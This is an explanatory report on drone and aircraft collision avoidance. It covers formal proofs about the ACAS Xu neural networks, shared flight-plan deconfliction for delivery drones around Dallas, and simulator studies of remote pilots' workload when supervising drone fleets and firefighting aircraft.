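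A network only approximates the table. An engineer can read any entry in the table, but a network calculates its answers from thousands of numbers that mean little individually. It may reproduce the table well at every tested point and still give a bad answer between those points.

In 2017 a team led by Stanford University researchers published Reluplex, a program that can check whether a network has a stated property for every input in a given range. Each neuron in these networks either passes on a positive sum or outputs zero. Once the active neurons are known, the rest is linear arithmetic. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states, too many to try one by one. Reluplex searched for an input that would break the property, and considered a neuron's two cases separately only when it had to. If it showed that no such input existed, it had proved the property.

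One of these properties is that the network commands a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every distance, angle and speed in the specified range, which testing cannot do. But the property does not specify the direction of the turn, so a network that always commanded a turn towards the other aircraft could satisfy it.

### Proving that the aircraft do not collide

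Researchers have to follow the whole encounter to show that a network prevents collisions. The network outputs a turn command, both aircraft move, and a second later a network runs again and may output a different command.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions in this sense. To make the proof easier, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the uncrewed aircraft followed every order immediately and exactly, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, which left a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible collision to check whether an encounter could have led to it.

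The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, produced the same collision. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the uncrewed aircraft was already moving out of the way when the network turned it back into the faster aircraft's path. A system can therefore reduce collisions overall and still cause new ones, which an average such as the risk ratio can hide.

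Such failures were rare. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft also approached each other vertically, they found fewer than one collision per 15 million encounters, which testing alone could easily have missed. The failures also occurred in a research prototype, since the ACAS Xu standard uses tables instead of these networks.

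Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs allowed no collisions when the uncrewed aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). At 964 feet per second, they found another collision. The simulated Reapers in NASA's experiment were much slower, cruising at 110 to 140 knots. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe for one pair of fixed speeds, about 118 knots for the uncrewed aircraft and 110 for the intruder. These speeds are closer to a real drone's, but the proof does not extend to an intruder flying at 150 knots. Neither proof applies to the original networks, so the aircraft's software would have to include the rounding step.

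*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had earlier reached a more favourable result with simpler systems. It presents two open-source examples modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, and proves both safe under its assumptions. According to Bak and Tran, the method can allow for sensor errors, imprecise turns and slow pilots, but an analysis of the horizontal system covered only one fixed speed for each aircraft. The two studies suggest that such proofs are feasible, but that a result for a simplified system is weak evidence about a larger one.

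### Learning a policy without a table

The 45 networks copy a table produced by dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning instead trains a network by trial and error in a simulator, without a table. The network can handle continuous positions and speeds, which a table has to divide into steps. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe the results of this approach as often brittle and in need of careful tuning to make them safe.

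Engineers can pair the learned policy with a simpler fallback that they have verified. The policy chooses efficient manoeuvres while there is time, and a monitor switches to the fallback if the situation becomes dangerous. Engineers then do not have to prove anything about the learned policy, but they must prove that the monitor always switches early enough, because even a perfect fallback cannot help once the policy has steered the aircraft into a position where a collision is unavoidable. The waiting map of Tabassum and Bai addresses a similar problem, with a slow pilot in place of the learned policy.

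### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a network covers only how the network responds to the data it receives, so the proof does not apply when the radar has not detected a light aircraft. NASA's Tigershark flights, in which the prototype radar was unsteady, showed that this is a practical concern.

Bak and Tran's proof also assumes immediate turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A real aircraft takes time to bank, and if a remote pilot has to approve the turn, it may begin many seconds later. A proof for automatic execution therefore does not apply to a system that waits for approval.

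Collision avoidance software has to assume something about how the other aircraft will fly, because no system can guarantee an escape from a faster aircraft whose pilot is trying to cause a collision. Researchers can replace the assumption that the other aircraft will fly straight with a limited range of turns and speed changes, but its pilot may still fly outside that range.

Finally, a proof covers only the specified property. Bak and Tran looked for near mid-air collisions between two aircraft and checked their positions once a second. Their proofs do not show that the aircraft stay well clear, avoid a third aircraft or return to their routes without a new conflict. Even a system that meets its full specification may not prevent an accident. In January 2025 a regional airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although, according to Katz and colleagues, TCAS had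 performed as intended. They see the accident as a reason to use ACAS Xr to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

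## Shared traffic management for delivery drones

Around Dallas and Fort Worth in Texas, competing delivery companies keep their drones apart mainly by strategic deconfliction, in which their computers exchange flight plans before take-off and change any that overlap, without an air traffic controller. Collision avoidance software such as ACAS sXu acts shortly before two aircraft would collide, and would act only if this planning failed. Good planning also spares remote pilots most of the conflicts between their own drones.

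### Who flies over Dallas

The best-documented operator is Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. According to the FAA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC* (2025), Wing holds an air carrier certificate and an exemption that lets it deliver goods beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's first environmental approval, in February 2022, covered Frisco and Little Elm, north of Dallas. By April 2025 Wing had permission for 25 launch sites, each making up to 400 deliveries a day, and wanted 75. That would raise the maximum from 10,000 deliveries a day to 30,000, although Wing expected to start well below the new limit. Each site serves customers up to six miles away.

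Other companies want the same customers. CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies* lists seven operators in the airspace-sharing project: Wing, Zipline, Flytrex, DroneUp, Manna, UPS Flight Forward and Amazon's Prime Air. *Drone delivery could cut pollution. Can communities live with the noise?* (Liu, 2026) reports on Amazon's flights in the suburb of Richardson.

In July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace, the first such approval for commercial drones in the United States. Bloomberg News' *FAA Clears Drone Companies to Operate in Shared Airspace* reports that they could do this over the Dallas and Fort Worth suburbs without observers on the ground watching the sky. Wing (2025) reports that it and Flytrex were the first two US delivery companies to coordinate this way in daily operations, which they announced in May 2025.

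A company needs FAA permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight, and the planning service needs a separate letter of acceptance. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* explains that the letter means the FAA has assessed how far the service reduces risk, so operators can count the service towards their own safety case. The letter is not a certification. A 2025 paper the United States submitted to ICAO, *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States*, dates the first letters, for Wing and Zipline, to July 2024. DroneUp and ANRA Technologies followed in October. According to FAA slides, the scheme covers only uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet, and only the risk of drones colliding with each other.

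### How the companies exchange plans

The companies follow ASTM standard F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). In this standard, a "service supplier" is the software that plans flights and exchanges data with other companies' software. An operator can run its own or pay another company to provide it.

The supplier first describes the flight as a chain of overlapping boxes of airspace. Each box, or 4D volume, has a start time (the earliest the drone might enter) and an end time (the latest it might leave). The chain is called the flight's "operational intent".

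The supplier then queries a discovery service for other flights planned nearby. The service stores only the approximate location of each planned flight and the contact details of the supplier responsible for it. Because it compares areas coarsely, it finds every real overlap but sometimes also returns a flight that is merely close. The supplier then fetches the exact volumes directly from the other suppliers and compares them with its own.

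Under the standard, two plans conflict if a volume from one shares at least one point with a volume from the other and their times overlap. This test is stricter than the one pilots use in flight, since the drones themselves might pass hundreds of feet apart.

If there is a conflict, the supplier can delay the flight, reroute it or change its height. The supplier chooses the method, but the standard specifies which flight has to change. A higher-priority flight keeps its plan. If the flights have equal priority and the regulator does not allow overlaps, the one planned first keeps its plan. If the supplier cannot find a clear route, the drone stays on the ground.

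Two companies might also plan crossing flights at the same time, before either can see the other's plan. Every plan therefore has a version number that changes with each edit, so the system can check that a supplier has compared its flight with the latest plans.

Exchanging volumes instead of routes means that only a drone's own supplier needs to know how accurately it flies or how wind affects it. The supplier makes the volumes large enough to allow for both, and everyone else avoids them.

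### Two crossing deliveries

Suppose two drones are due to cross at right angles at the same height. Both fly at 59 miles an hour, the cruising speed the FAA gives for Wing's drones, or about 86.5 feet a second. The other figures are invented. Each route has a volume around the crossing that is 200 feet wide and 865 feet long, so a drone takes ten seconds to fly through it. The supplier adds five seconds before and after, in case the drone is early or late.

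The first drone is due to enter its volume at 12:00:00 and leave at 12:00:10, so its supplier reserves the volume from 11:59:55 to 12:00:15. The second is due to enter its own volume at 12:00:12, and its supplier reserves that volume from 12:00:07 to 12:00:27. The reservations overlap for eight seconds, so the plans conflict, even though the drones would pass the crossing point 12 seconds apart and never come within 700 feet of each other. The second supplier can resolve the conflict by delaying its drone by just over eight seconds or by changing its height. Wing's drones cruise between 150 and 300 feet, which leaves room for two layers of volumes 60 feet tall with a gap between them.

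Five seconds may be too little. A package that takes a while to load makes the drone late for every volume on its route, and wind can do the same. If the timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five seconds, the choice of margin has these effects:

| Margin before and after | Time reserved per flight | Delay for the second drone | Maximum flights an hour through the crossing | Flights outside their reserved time |
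| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 8 seconds | 180 | 32% |
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 18 seconds | 120 | 4.6% |
| 15 seconds | 40 seconds | 28 seconds | 90 | 0.3% |

Tripling the margin halves the capacity of the crossing but makes a drone about a hundred times less likely to miss its slot. A missed slot causes a collision only if another drone is in the same place at the same time. Halving the length of the volumes helps much less, because the reservation in the last row would still take 35 seconds.

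Width involves the same trade-off. A mile-wide stretch of airspace has room for 26 parallel routes 200 feet wide, but only 13 that are 400 feet wide. A company that invests in more accurate navigation can use narrower volumes, which leaves more space for itself and its competitors.

Even the widest time margin in the table would leave enough capacity for one of today's launch sites. A site making 400 deliveries over a 12-hour day averages 33 an hour, or 67 flights counting each direction separately. That is within the limit of 90 even if every flight used the same crossing, and Wing's software deliberately varies the routes to spread them out. Capacity would run short first where several sites overlap, at the busiest times of day, or close to a launch site, as it did for the swarm at Fort Campbell.

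### When a drone leaves its volume

The plans keep drones apart only if the drones follow them. ASTM's standard has two ways to check this, which it calls conformance monitoring. The first is to review a company's flights over time. If its drones stray too often, the company may have drawn its volumes too small or misjudged how its drones fly. This review can reveal a recurring problem, but it doesn't protect another drone that is in the way when one strays.

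The second takes place during the flight. The supplier compares the drone's reported position with its planned volume, and also treats a long gap in the reports as a departure from the plan. If the drone departs from the plan, the supplier adds new volumes wherever it may go, even if they overlap with other flights, and notifies nearby suppliers, whose operators decide whether to reroute. If the drone returns to its planned volume, the original plan resumes. If it stays outside for too long or can no longer return, its flight becomes "contingent" and cannot go back to normal status.

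The new volumes can be very large. If a drone is out of control with enough battery for another three miles, the supplier may have to mark everything within its range, about 28 square miles. The last three miles of a planned route 200 feet wide would have covered about a tenth of a square mile. Every flight inside the larger area might need a new plan at once, and those flights could include most of a remote pilot's fleet.

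Dallas seems to have started without the live warnings. The FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* describes a plan to begin with monitoring over time only. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, which summarises a report by Virginia Tech's drone test centre, names conflict detection and monitoring over time as the services in use. In September 2025, ICAO's paper still listed live monitoring among the features to be added. Without live monitoring, the operator of a stray drone has to warn other operators in some other way, or their drones have to detect the stray one themselves.

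### From field tests to daily flights

Between July 2022 and April 2023, the FAA, NASA and six service suppliers tested the standard in New York State, Virginia and Texas using real and simulated flights. According to the FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023), suppliers usually had a plan accepted on the first attempt, though one flight took six attempts. The planners could see all the other flights on their screens, which probably helped. At the Virginia and Texas sites, up to six drones shared areas of 0.2 and 0.4 square miles.

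The tests suggested that people would struggle to resolve conflicts between flight plans by hand as traffic grew, so the FAA said automation could reduce the burden on pilots. Some suppliers' software could replan a flight in the air, while others' needed the drone to land first, which is of little use when a drone's route has just become unsafe.

Flytrex (2026) reports that it and Wing flew about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace around Little Elm and Wylie, in the Dallas area, in January and February 2026. The two companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and their combined daily flights more than tripled from January to February. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operation. Flytrex says the shared traffic management system deconflicted every flight plan, with "zero airspace conflicts".

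This is good evidence that two competitors' software can work together every day, but weaker evidence about safety, because Flytrex does not define "airspace conflict". If the term means two overlapping plans, zero conflicts is the expected result, because the software should reject such plans. The release does not report how often drones left their volumes, how close any two came, or how often the service failed.

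Even if the zero refers to dangerous encounters, 8,000 flights are too few to rule out a rate of about one in 2,700. At Wing's ceiling of 10,000 deliveries a day, that rate would mean nearly four dangerous encounters a day. The release's headline figure is nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, but the text gives only the 8,000 over two months.

### Aircraft that share no plan

ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes a collision between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends heavily on how often drones stray from their plans and on how many operators take part, because both drones in an encounter have to share their plans. If 90% of drones take part, both do in only 81% of random encounters. If sharing plans cuts the risk in those encounters by a factor of 100, the total risk falls only about fivefold, because the other 19% of encounters are as dangerous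 as before. With 99% taking part, it falls 34-fold.

Crewed aircraft take no part in the exchange, except that an authority can publish a volume of airspace around a planned crewed flight, such as a helicopter landing at an accident, which the drone companies' software can then plan around. For all other crewed flights, the FAA requires drone operators to avoid the aircraft by using either people watching the sky or a detect-and-avoid system.

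A radio receiver on the drone can pick up aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B. Some low-flying aircraft, such as crop dusters, may not, so Zipline developed an acoustic system. Microphones on the drone pick up the sound of an approaching aircraft, and software works out its direction and steers the drone away. The other aircraft needs no equipment, and microphones weigh much less than a radar. But a glider makes little noise, and sound takes more than nine seconds to travel two miles. In that time, a light aircraft flying at 120 miles an hour covers about 1,650 feet.

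ASSURE, a group of universities working for the FAA, found in simulations and flight tests that small drones need a detection range of no more than two miles for crewed aircraft (*Propose UAS Right-of-Way Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations and Safety*, 2024). If a light aircraft and a Wing drone approach head-on at a combined 179 miles an hour, a drone that detects the aircraft at two miles has about 33 seconds before the two are within 2,000 feet of each other, the margin in the small-drone standard. NASA's pilots needed about 30 seconds to send a command to the second of two aircraft in trouble. A pilot supervising several drones could easily be too late, so the drone has to manoeuvre on its own.

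### Who gives way

ASSURE recommends that small drones always give way to crewed aircraft. An FAA advisory committee had proposed the reverse for some flights below 400 feet, to make drone operations easier. The researchers disagree because a pilot can seldom see a small drone in time to avoid it. They argue that the duty to avoid a collision should fall on whoever can detect the other aircraft. They cite a 1999 case in which a judge dismissed a right-of-way charge against a pilot who had collided with a helicopter in Alaska, because the pilot had not seen it until it was too late.

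When two drones meet, ASSURE would keep the right-of-way rules that pilots already know. If they meet head-on, both turn right. If their paths cross, the drone on the right goes first. The researchers generally prefer turns to climbs and descents because there is little height to spare below 400 feet and altitude readings can be wrong. But in their simulations, vertical manoeuvres worked better for drones that climb well and measure their position accurately.

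*Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) describes a system in which one person supervises several drones. When a drone detects a crewed aircraft, it automatically descends to a preset height above the local obstacles but below normal crewed traffic. The descent is simple and predictable, and the pilot has nothing to decide. The paper also lists traffic management among the additions that would let one person supervise more drones.

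A drone that turns or descends to avoid a light aircraft can leave its planned volume and enter another drone's. ASTM's standard does not cover avoidance in flight, so exchanging plans cannot guarantee that the escape path is clear of other drones. Each drone would have to detect the others, or at least receive a warning that one has left its volume.

ASSURE also proposes that pilots without ADS-B reserve blocks of airspace below 400 feet. A crop duster could book the air above a field for an hour, and drones unable to detect the plane would stay out. This would bring crewed flights into the planning system without new equipment, but only if pilots make the bookings, and the researchers note that pilots make poor use of the existing system of notices. In most of their flight tests, even a 2,000-foot buffer around the reserved block was inadequate, mainly because of environmental conditions.

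### Bad data, outages and competition

Live monitoring checks a drone's reported position, which may differ from its true position. If its GPS position is wrong by 150 feet, a drone can be 50 feet outside a 200-foot-wide volume while its reports place it in the middle. Neither its supplier nor its remote pilot would get a warning. Wider volumes protect against small errors but reduce capacity, as already described. False messages are another danger. In its slides, the FAA warns that others could intercept data sent over the public internet and that suppliers need to verify who sent a message.

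The standard handles outages better before take-off than after. The discovery service runs as several synchronised copies, so a supplier can switch to another if one fails. If a supplier itself fails, its drones cannot activate new flights, which is inconvenient but safe. Drones already in the air can continue through volumes that the other companies know about, but their supplier can no longer announce a change. In the 2023 field test, the suppliers had not fully implemented the part of the standard for deciding which services were available. An outage would also affect all of a company's drones at once, so its pilots would struggle to handle them one by one.

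The companies also compete for airspace. A rule that favours the first plan is easy to automate, but it rewards whoever can plan earliest. A company delivering parcels in scheduled slots could reserve the best routes before a restaurant customer orders dinner. Reserving more airspace than a flight needs would also take space from competitors. ASTM's 2021 standard sets no fairness requirements and only makes suppliers log data that could inform later rules. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* is due to address priority, negotiation and fairness.

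Priority matters most for emergency services. Police in Arlington, Texas, took part in a demonstration of the shared system in November 2024, but in September 2025 the United States still listed prioritisation as a feature to add. Under the first-come rule alone, police would have to route a drone around any food delivery whose flight plan was filed first.

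## Delivery drones and firefighting aircraft: two simulator studies

Shared planning removes most conflicts between delivery drones before take-off, but the remote pilot still has to watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather. The delivery companies want one pilot to do this for dozens of drones. Julie Adams, who also measured the commander's workload in the OFFSET swarm trials, led simulator studies of this job and a busier one at Oregon State University. In one study, pilots supervised up to 96 delivery drones and their workload stayed normal. In the other, pilots in charge of only four firefighting aircraft did worse when they had to avoid intruders themselves.

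### Predictions without pilots

The research began with a project for the FAA called A26. US rules forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, and the FAA wanted to know what pilots would need to be able to do if it relaxed that rule. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviews about 100 earlier papers and finds large gaps. The experiments used groups of two to 20 vehicles, but participants generally held no drone pilot's certificate, and few studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions. None of the experiments used real aircraft on missions like those companies were planning.

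The team then built computer models of two jobs. In one, a supervisor in an air-conditioned room is responsible for up to 100 delivery drones that work independently. In the other, up to 11 drones of different types start controlled fires along a ridge, in difficult terrain and weather, and have to coordinate. For the delivery job alone, the team wrote 38 unexpected events and ten distractions.

According to FAA (2021), the plan in August 2021 still included a simulation with real people to validate the results. A month later the team dropped the simulation and extended the modelling instead. A26 therefore ended without checking its predictions against real supervisors.

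### An hour in charge of the fleet

NASA funded a follow-up with real pilots. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested Wing's pilots at a Wing training facility, on the company's simulator and with the software they used at work. The simulated deliveries covered a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth, larger than the pilots normally supervised.

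Each pilot sat in front of two screens. One showed the drones and a text weather report. The other showed a message channel and the crewed aircraft in the area, including real ones flying at the time. The drones accepted orders, flew their routes and delivered packages without help. The pilot's main control was a pause command, which stopped new departures while drones already in the air finished their deliveries and flew home. The researchers left out of the simulation a command that makes drones land at once, which pilots use very rarely.

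Seven pilots took part. The researchers excluded one because wrong simulator settings had led that pilot to keep deliveries paused for most of the session. The other six had been in their jobs at Wing for an average of a year and a half.

Each pilot completed two 60-minute trials. In the first, three pilots supervised an average of 27 drones flying from ten launch sites, and the other three supervised 31 drones from 24 sites. After a break of at least 90 minutes, all six supervised a larger fleet from 24 sites, with an average of 76 drones in the air and a maximum of 96. The average was about 90 in the first week and about 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.

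The hour always had the same six ten-minute blocks. The first, third and fifth were quiet. One crewed aircraft approached the drones in the second block, two approached in the fourth, and the weather turned bad in the sixth. The researchers meant the aircraft to come close enough to be worth watching but not close enough to justify a pause. The bad weather, which was high winds in the first trial and low cloud in the second, required a pause.

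The pilots wore a chest strap, armbands, a microphone and glasses that tracked their eyes. An algorithm turned heart rate, breathing, muscle activity, speech and eye movements into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. Scores below 20 counted as underload, and scores of 60 or more counted as overload. The pilots also rated their own workload twice in each block.

### Workload hardly changed

| | 27 drones, 10 sites | 31 drones, 24 sites | 76 drones, 24 sites |
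| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Workload from sensors, whole trial | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| – first quiet block | 31.7 | 34.2 | 30.7 |
| – one crewed aircraft | 30.4 | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| – two crewed aircraft | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.2 |
| – last quiet block | 25.3 | 24.5 | 27.7 |
| – bad weather | 28.7 | 28.2 | 30.5 |
| Pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
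| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The sensors showed almost the same average workload with 76 drones as with 27 or 31, and no pilot reached overload at any point. The method can detect overload, since the same laboratory's sensors had registered it repeatedly in the OFFSET commander. One approaching aircraft raised workload slightly, by about the same amount for small and large fleets. The pilots' own ratings were even lower than the sensor estimates. Their ratings for the large fleet averaged 18.4 on a scale where the lowest possible score is 14.3, which means that they found it very easy.

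The eye-tracking data suggest a reason for this. Pilots spent 54% of the recorded viewing time on the display of crewed traffic with the small fleets and 60% with the large one. The share spent on the display of Wing's own drones fell from 21% to 18%, even though the pilots had about two and a half times as many drones to supervise. With the large fleet, they also used the controls and reference materials less often, about 206 times per trial compared with 263. Their job did not require them to check each drone, and an approaching light aircraft needed the same attention whether it was near 30 drones or 76.

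The number of launch sites may have mattered more, but the evidence is weak. The three pilots with 24 sites together made 1,031 inputs and queries, nearly twice as many as the three with ten sites, who made 544. Individual pilots made between 83 and 548 per trial, so one busy pilot could account for much of the difference.

### The weather report that some pilots missed

The researchers measured situation awareness with three questions in each block. They first asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and later asked twice whether the pilot expected to change the state of the system within the next few minutes. The pilots answered more than 92% of the questions correctly in every condition, which Adams and colleagues describe as very good.

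However, the questions were easy. When no crewed aircraft was approaching, any aircraft on the screen counted as a correct answer to the first question. The correct answer to the other two was almost always "no". A pilot who paid no attention, named any aircraft and always answered "no" would have scored at least 14 out of 18, or 78%.

The pilots gave 12 wrong answers out of 216. Nine of those came in the bad-weather block, the only one that required them to act. In the first trial, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them, more than two minutes after the weather report changed. Three still had not paused them by the next question, nearly six minutes after the change. These pilots had either missed the new report or not acted on it, although the researchers had told all but the first two participants roughly when to expect it.

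Nothing drew the pilots' attention to the change, as with the unnoticed waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured. The weather report was a few lines of code on a slide. The researchers used it because they could not manipulate the live weather tools that Wing's pilots normally use. A pilot with those tools might react sooner.

These misses were more common with the small fleets, so they are not evidence that a large fleet makes pilots less attentive. In the second trial, only two of the 12 answers to the later questions in the weather block were wrong, and the researchers attributed the improvement to practice.

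A larger fleet does increase the consequences of the same delay. If each delivery flight lasts ten minutes (an invented figure), a fleet with 29 drones in the air launches about three every minute, so about 17 more take off into the wind during a six-minute delay. With 76 drones in the air, about 45 more do. The pilot's workload would be the same in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

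### A formula in which each extra drone counts for less

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted the pilots' workload with IMPRINT Pro, a program that simulates people carrying out tasks. The program normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra aircraft. Adams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for drones that fly themselves and replaced it with

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, n is the number of drones, and a is the workload from supervising one drone, since the natural logarithm of 1 is zero. The rate r determines how quickly workload grows. The researchers set r at 0.5 based on Adams's experience with OFFSET and A26, rather than fitting it to data from Wing's pilots.

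With r at 0.5, each doubling of the fleet adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 35% of the workload of a single drone. Going from one drone to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100. Between the averages of 27.3 and 76.3 drones, the predicted workload rises by a factor of

(1 + 0.5 × ln 76.3) / (1 + 0.5 × ln 27.3) = 3.168 / 2.654 = 1.19

That is a rise of 19%. A linear model, in which each drone adds the same amount, predicts a rise of about 180%.

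The logarithm is based on the assumption that the pilot's work is mainly visual scanning and that people scan larger groups more efficiently, so workload grows more slowly than the number of drones. This is plausible when a drone in trouble stands out, for example because the software has coloured it red. But if the pilot has to examine every symbol to find the right one, search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols. The right value of r therefore depends on the display and the task, and the researchers say it needs fitting to each use.

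Even with this formula, the model predicted overload in every condition. Its predictions averaged 78 for the small fleets and 92 for the large one, compared with about 29 from the sensors. The highest, for two crewed aircraft and the large fleet, was 119, which is above the maximum of the sensors' scale, so the two sets of numbers may not be directly comparable. The model also ranked the blocks' difficulty incorrectly. It counted two approaching aircraft as two separate tasks and rated that block by far the hardest, though it was among the easiest according to the sensors.

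Adams and colleagues blame the limits of the modelling program and the lack of good models for this kind of work. The main error may be that the formula's starting value is too high, which would make its predictions for a fleet too high even though the curve rises slowly. If the formula produced all of the predicted workload in the first quiet block, about 65 with the small fleets, its value for a single drone would be roughly 24, close to what the sensors recorded for an entire fleet.

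### Did the study debunk the theory?

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more aircraft harms a pilot's performance. They describe it as a theory from the early 2010s about ground robots, although Cummings and Mitchell had applied it to drones in 2008.

The results are strong evidence against the linear model. A 180% rise from 28.5 would have taken the pilots to about 80, far into overload, but no such rise occurred. However, the fan-out formula does not predict such a rise for every system. Wing's simulated drones could complete entire deliveries without a pilot's attention, so the formula would allow a very large fleet. In that respect, the study supports the older theory.

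It is harder to say whether the larger fleet had a small effect or none. The researchers hypothesised that the number of drones would make no difference, but failing to find a difference does not prove that there isn't one. An equivalence test would support this claim better. In such a test, researchers decide beforehand how large an increase would be harmless, then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

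The order of the trials adds to the doubt, because every pilot had the large fleet second, after an hour of practice. During the first trial, workload fell by six to ten points between the first and last quiet blocks as the pilots learned what to expect. The researchers' formula predicts an increase of only about five and a half points for the larger fleet, so practice could have hidden it. In the last quiet block of each trial, when the pilots had settled in, workload was two to three points higher with the large fleet, a difference well within the normal variation. It would have been better to give half the pilots the large fleet first.

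In one comparison, when two crewed aircraft approached, workload did rise more with the large fleet, mostly towards the end of the block. The difference was statistically reliable but very small. The researchers had also changed the encounter between trials so that the pilots would not just rely on memory. The two intruders were close together on the screen with the small fleets but far apart with the large fleet. The greater distance could explain the extra workload as easily as the larger number of drones.

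Six pilots is a small number, though not unusual for such specialised work. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, also used six expert pilots in its main test. Adams and colleagues calculated beforehand that six pilots would give them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in part of their analysis. That calculation concerns averages, but safety depends more on rare mistakes. The pilots in their study encountered 18 crewed aircraft while supervising the large fleet. Even if they had handled all 18 without a mistake, the true rate of mistakes could still have been as high as 15%.

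Wing's involvement also calls for some caution, because the company has an interest in a result that favours larger fleets. Its staff supplied the procedures and triggered the approaching aircraft, and the test subjects were Wing employees, tested on company premises. But NASA funded the study, and no outsider could have tested trained Wing pilots on Wing's real software without the company's help. The published tables are also detailed enough to show the missed weather reports.

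The most serious limitation is that the correct action was to watch and leave the system alone. No drone lost its link, left its route or failed to avoid another aircraft, and none of the crewed aircraft required a response. The study therefore could not test whether a pilot with 76 drones can find the one that has gone wrong, work out the problem and act in time. The pilots' workload occasionally dropped below 20, which raises Bainbridge's concern about people who watch a screen where little happens. One-hour trials with an event every 20 minutes or so don't show how alert pilots would stay over several uneventful hours.

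A pause would also have been slow to resolve a real conflict, because it only stops new departures. At Wing's cruising speed, a drone that has just taken off for one of the most distant customers will be in the air for about another 12 minutes. A pause reduces the number of drones that a light aircraft will meet later, but a drone already in front of the aircraft has to get out of the way by itself or receive a different command.

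The laboratory's later conclusions were more modest. In its summary of Adams's presentation, the m:N Working Group (2025), a NASA-sponsored group of experts from government, industry and universities, reports that the number of drones and launch sites "may not" affect performance. In a September 2025 modelling paper on supervising delivery drones over a large city, Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess described the effect of the number of aircraft on workload as small. Other visual and mental demands seemed to matter more. The evidence fits these statements better than the earlier claim to have debunked a theory.

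### Four aircraft over a wildfire

In the firefighting study, the pilots supervised fewer aircraft but had much more to do. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (October 2025) describes a simulated wildfire near Sisters, Oregon. The pilot works from an airport without a control tower and supervises four large uncrewed aircraft that drop water or fire retardant. The aircraft follow planned routes by themselves but need simple commands, for example to take off.

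The instructions come by radio from an "air boss", who coordinates the aircraft fighting the fire. When the air boss tells one of the four to take off, the pilot selects that aircraft on the screen, opens its command panel, arms it and sends the command. The pilot then holds down a button and confirms by radio. The remote pilot also has to listen for anything that matters while the pilots of crewed aircraft talk to each other on the radio.

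The remote pilot must also keep the four aircraft away from other traffic by changing their routes. The university describes a pilot who, while busy changing a route, hears the air boss again but cannot make out the instruction. A late or missing reply affects more than the pilot's own aircraft, because the air boss uses the replies to organise the whole operation.

All participants were certified pilots. As in the delivery study, they wore sensors and an eye tracker and rated seven kinds of workload from 1 to 7. They managed the four aircraft successfully even in complex situations, but their performance got worse when they had to avoid intruding aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant places.

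This finding is less precise than those from the delivery study. The university's account omits the number of pilots, their scores and what counted as success. The decline may have meant slower radio replies or aircraft that came too close to each other, which would have very different consequences for safety. As far as the account shows, the study also did not compare four aircraft with one or two, so the effect of the number of aircraft cannot be separated from the difficulty of the job.

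The result agrees with NASA's 2018 experiment, in which pilots were slow to reach the second of two aircraft in conflict. A pilot can look at only one part of a map at a time. In the delivery study, too, pilots with the large fleet made 18% more fixations when two intruders appeared far apart than when only one appeared. With the small fleets, where the two intruders were close together, the number of fixations fell by about 11%.

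### Why four aircraft can be harder than 76

| | Delivery drones | Firefighting aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft per pilot | 27 to 76 on average | 4 |
| Routine commands | None | Separate commands for each aircraft |
| Radio | None | Instructions from the air boss, replies, other pilots' conversations |
| Response to an intruder | Watch it and, if necessary, pause all departures | Change the route of the aircraft in its way |
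| Intruders that required action | None | Yes |
| Result | No clear change with more drones | Worse with intruders, especially two at once |

Adams explains that the pilot's task matters more than the number of aircraft. In the presentation to the m:N Working Group, Adams compared three uses of multiple aircraft and concluded that the need to communicate caused changes in workload and performance. The human's role, the size of the area and the complexity of the surroundings also affect them. Commercial UAV News later reported this as one of the meeting's notable findings.

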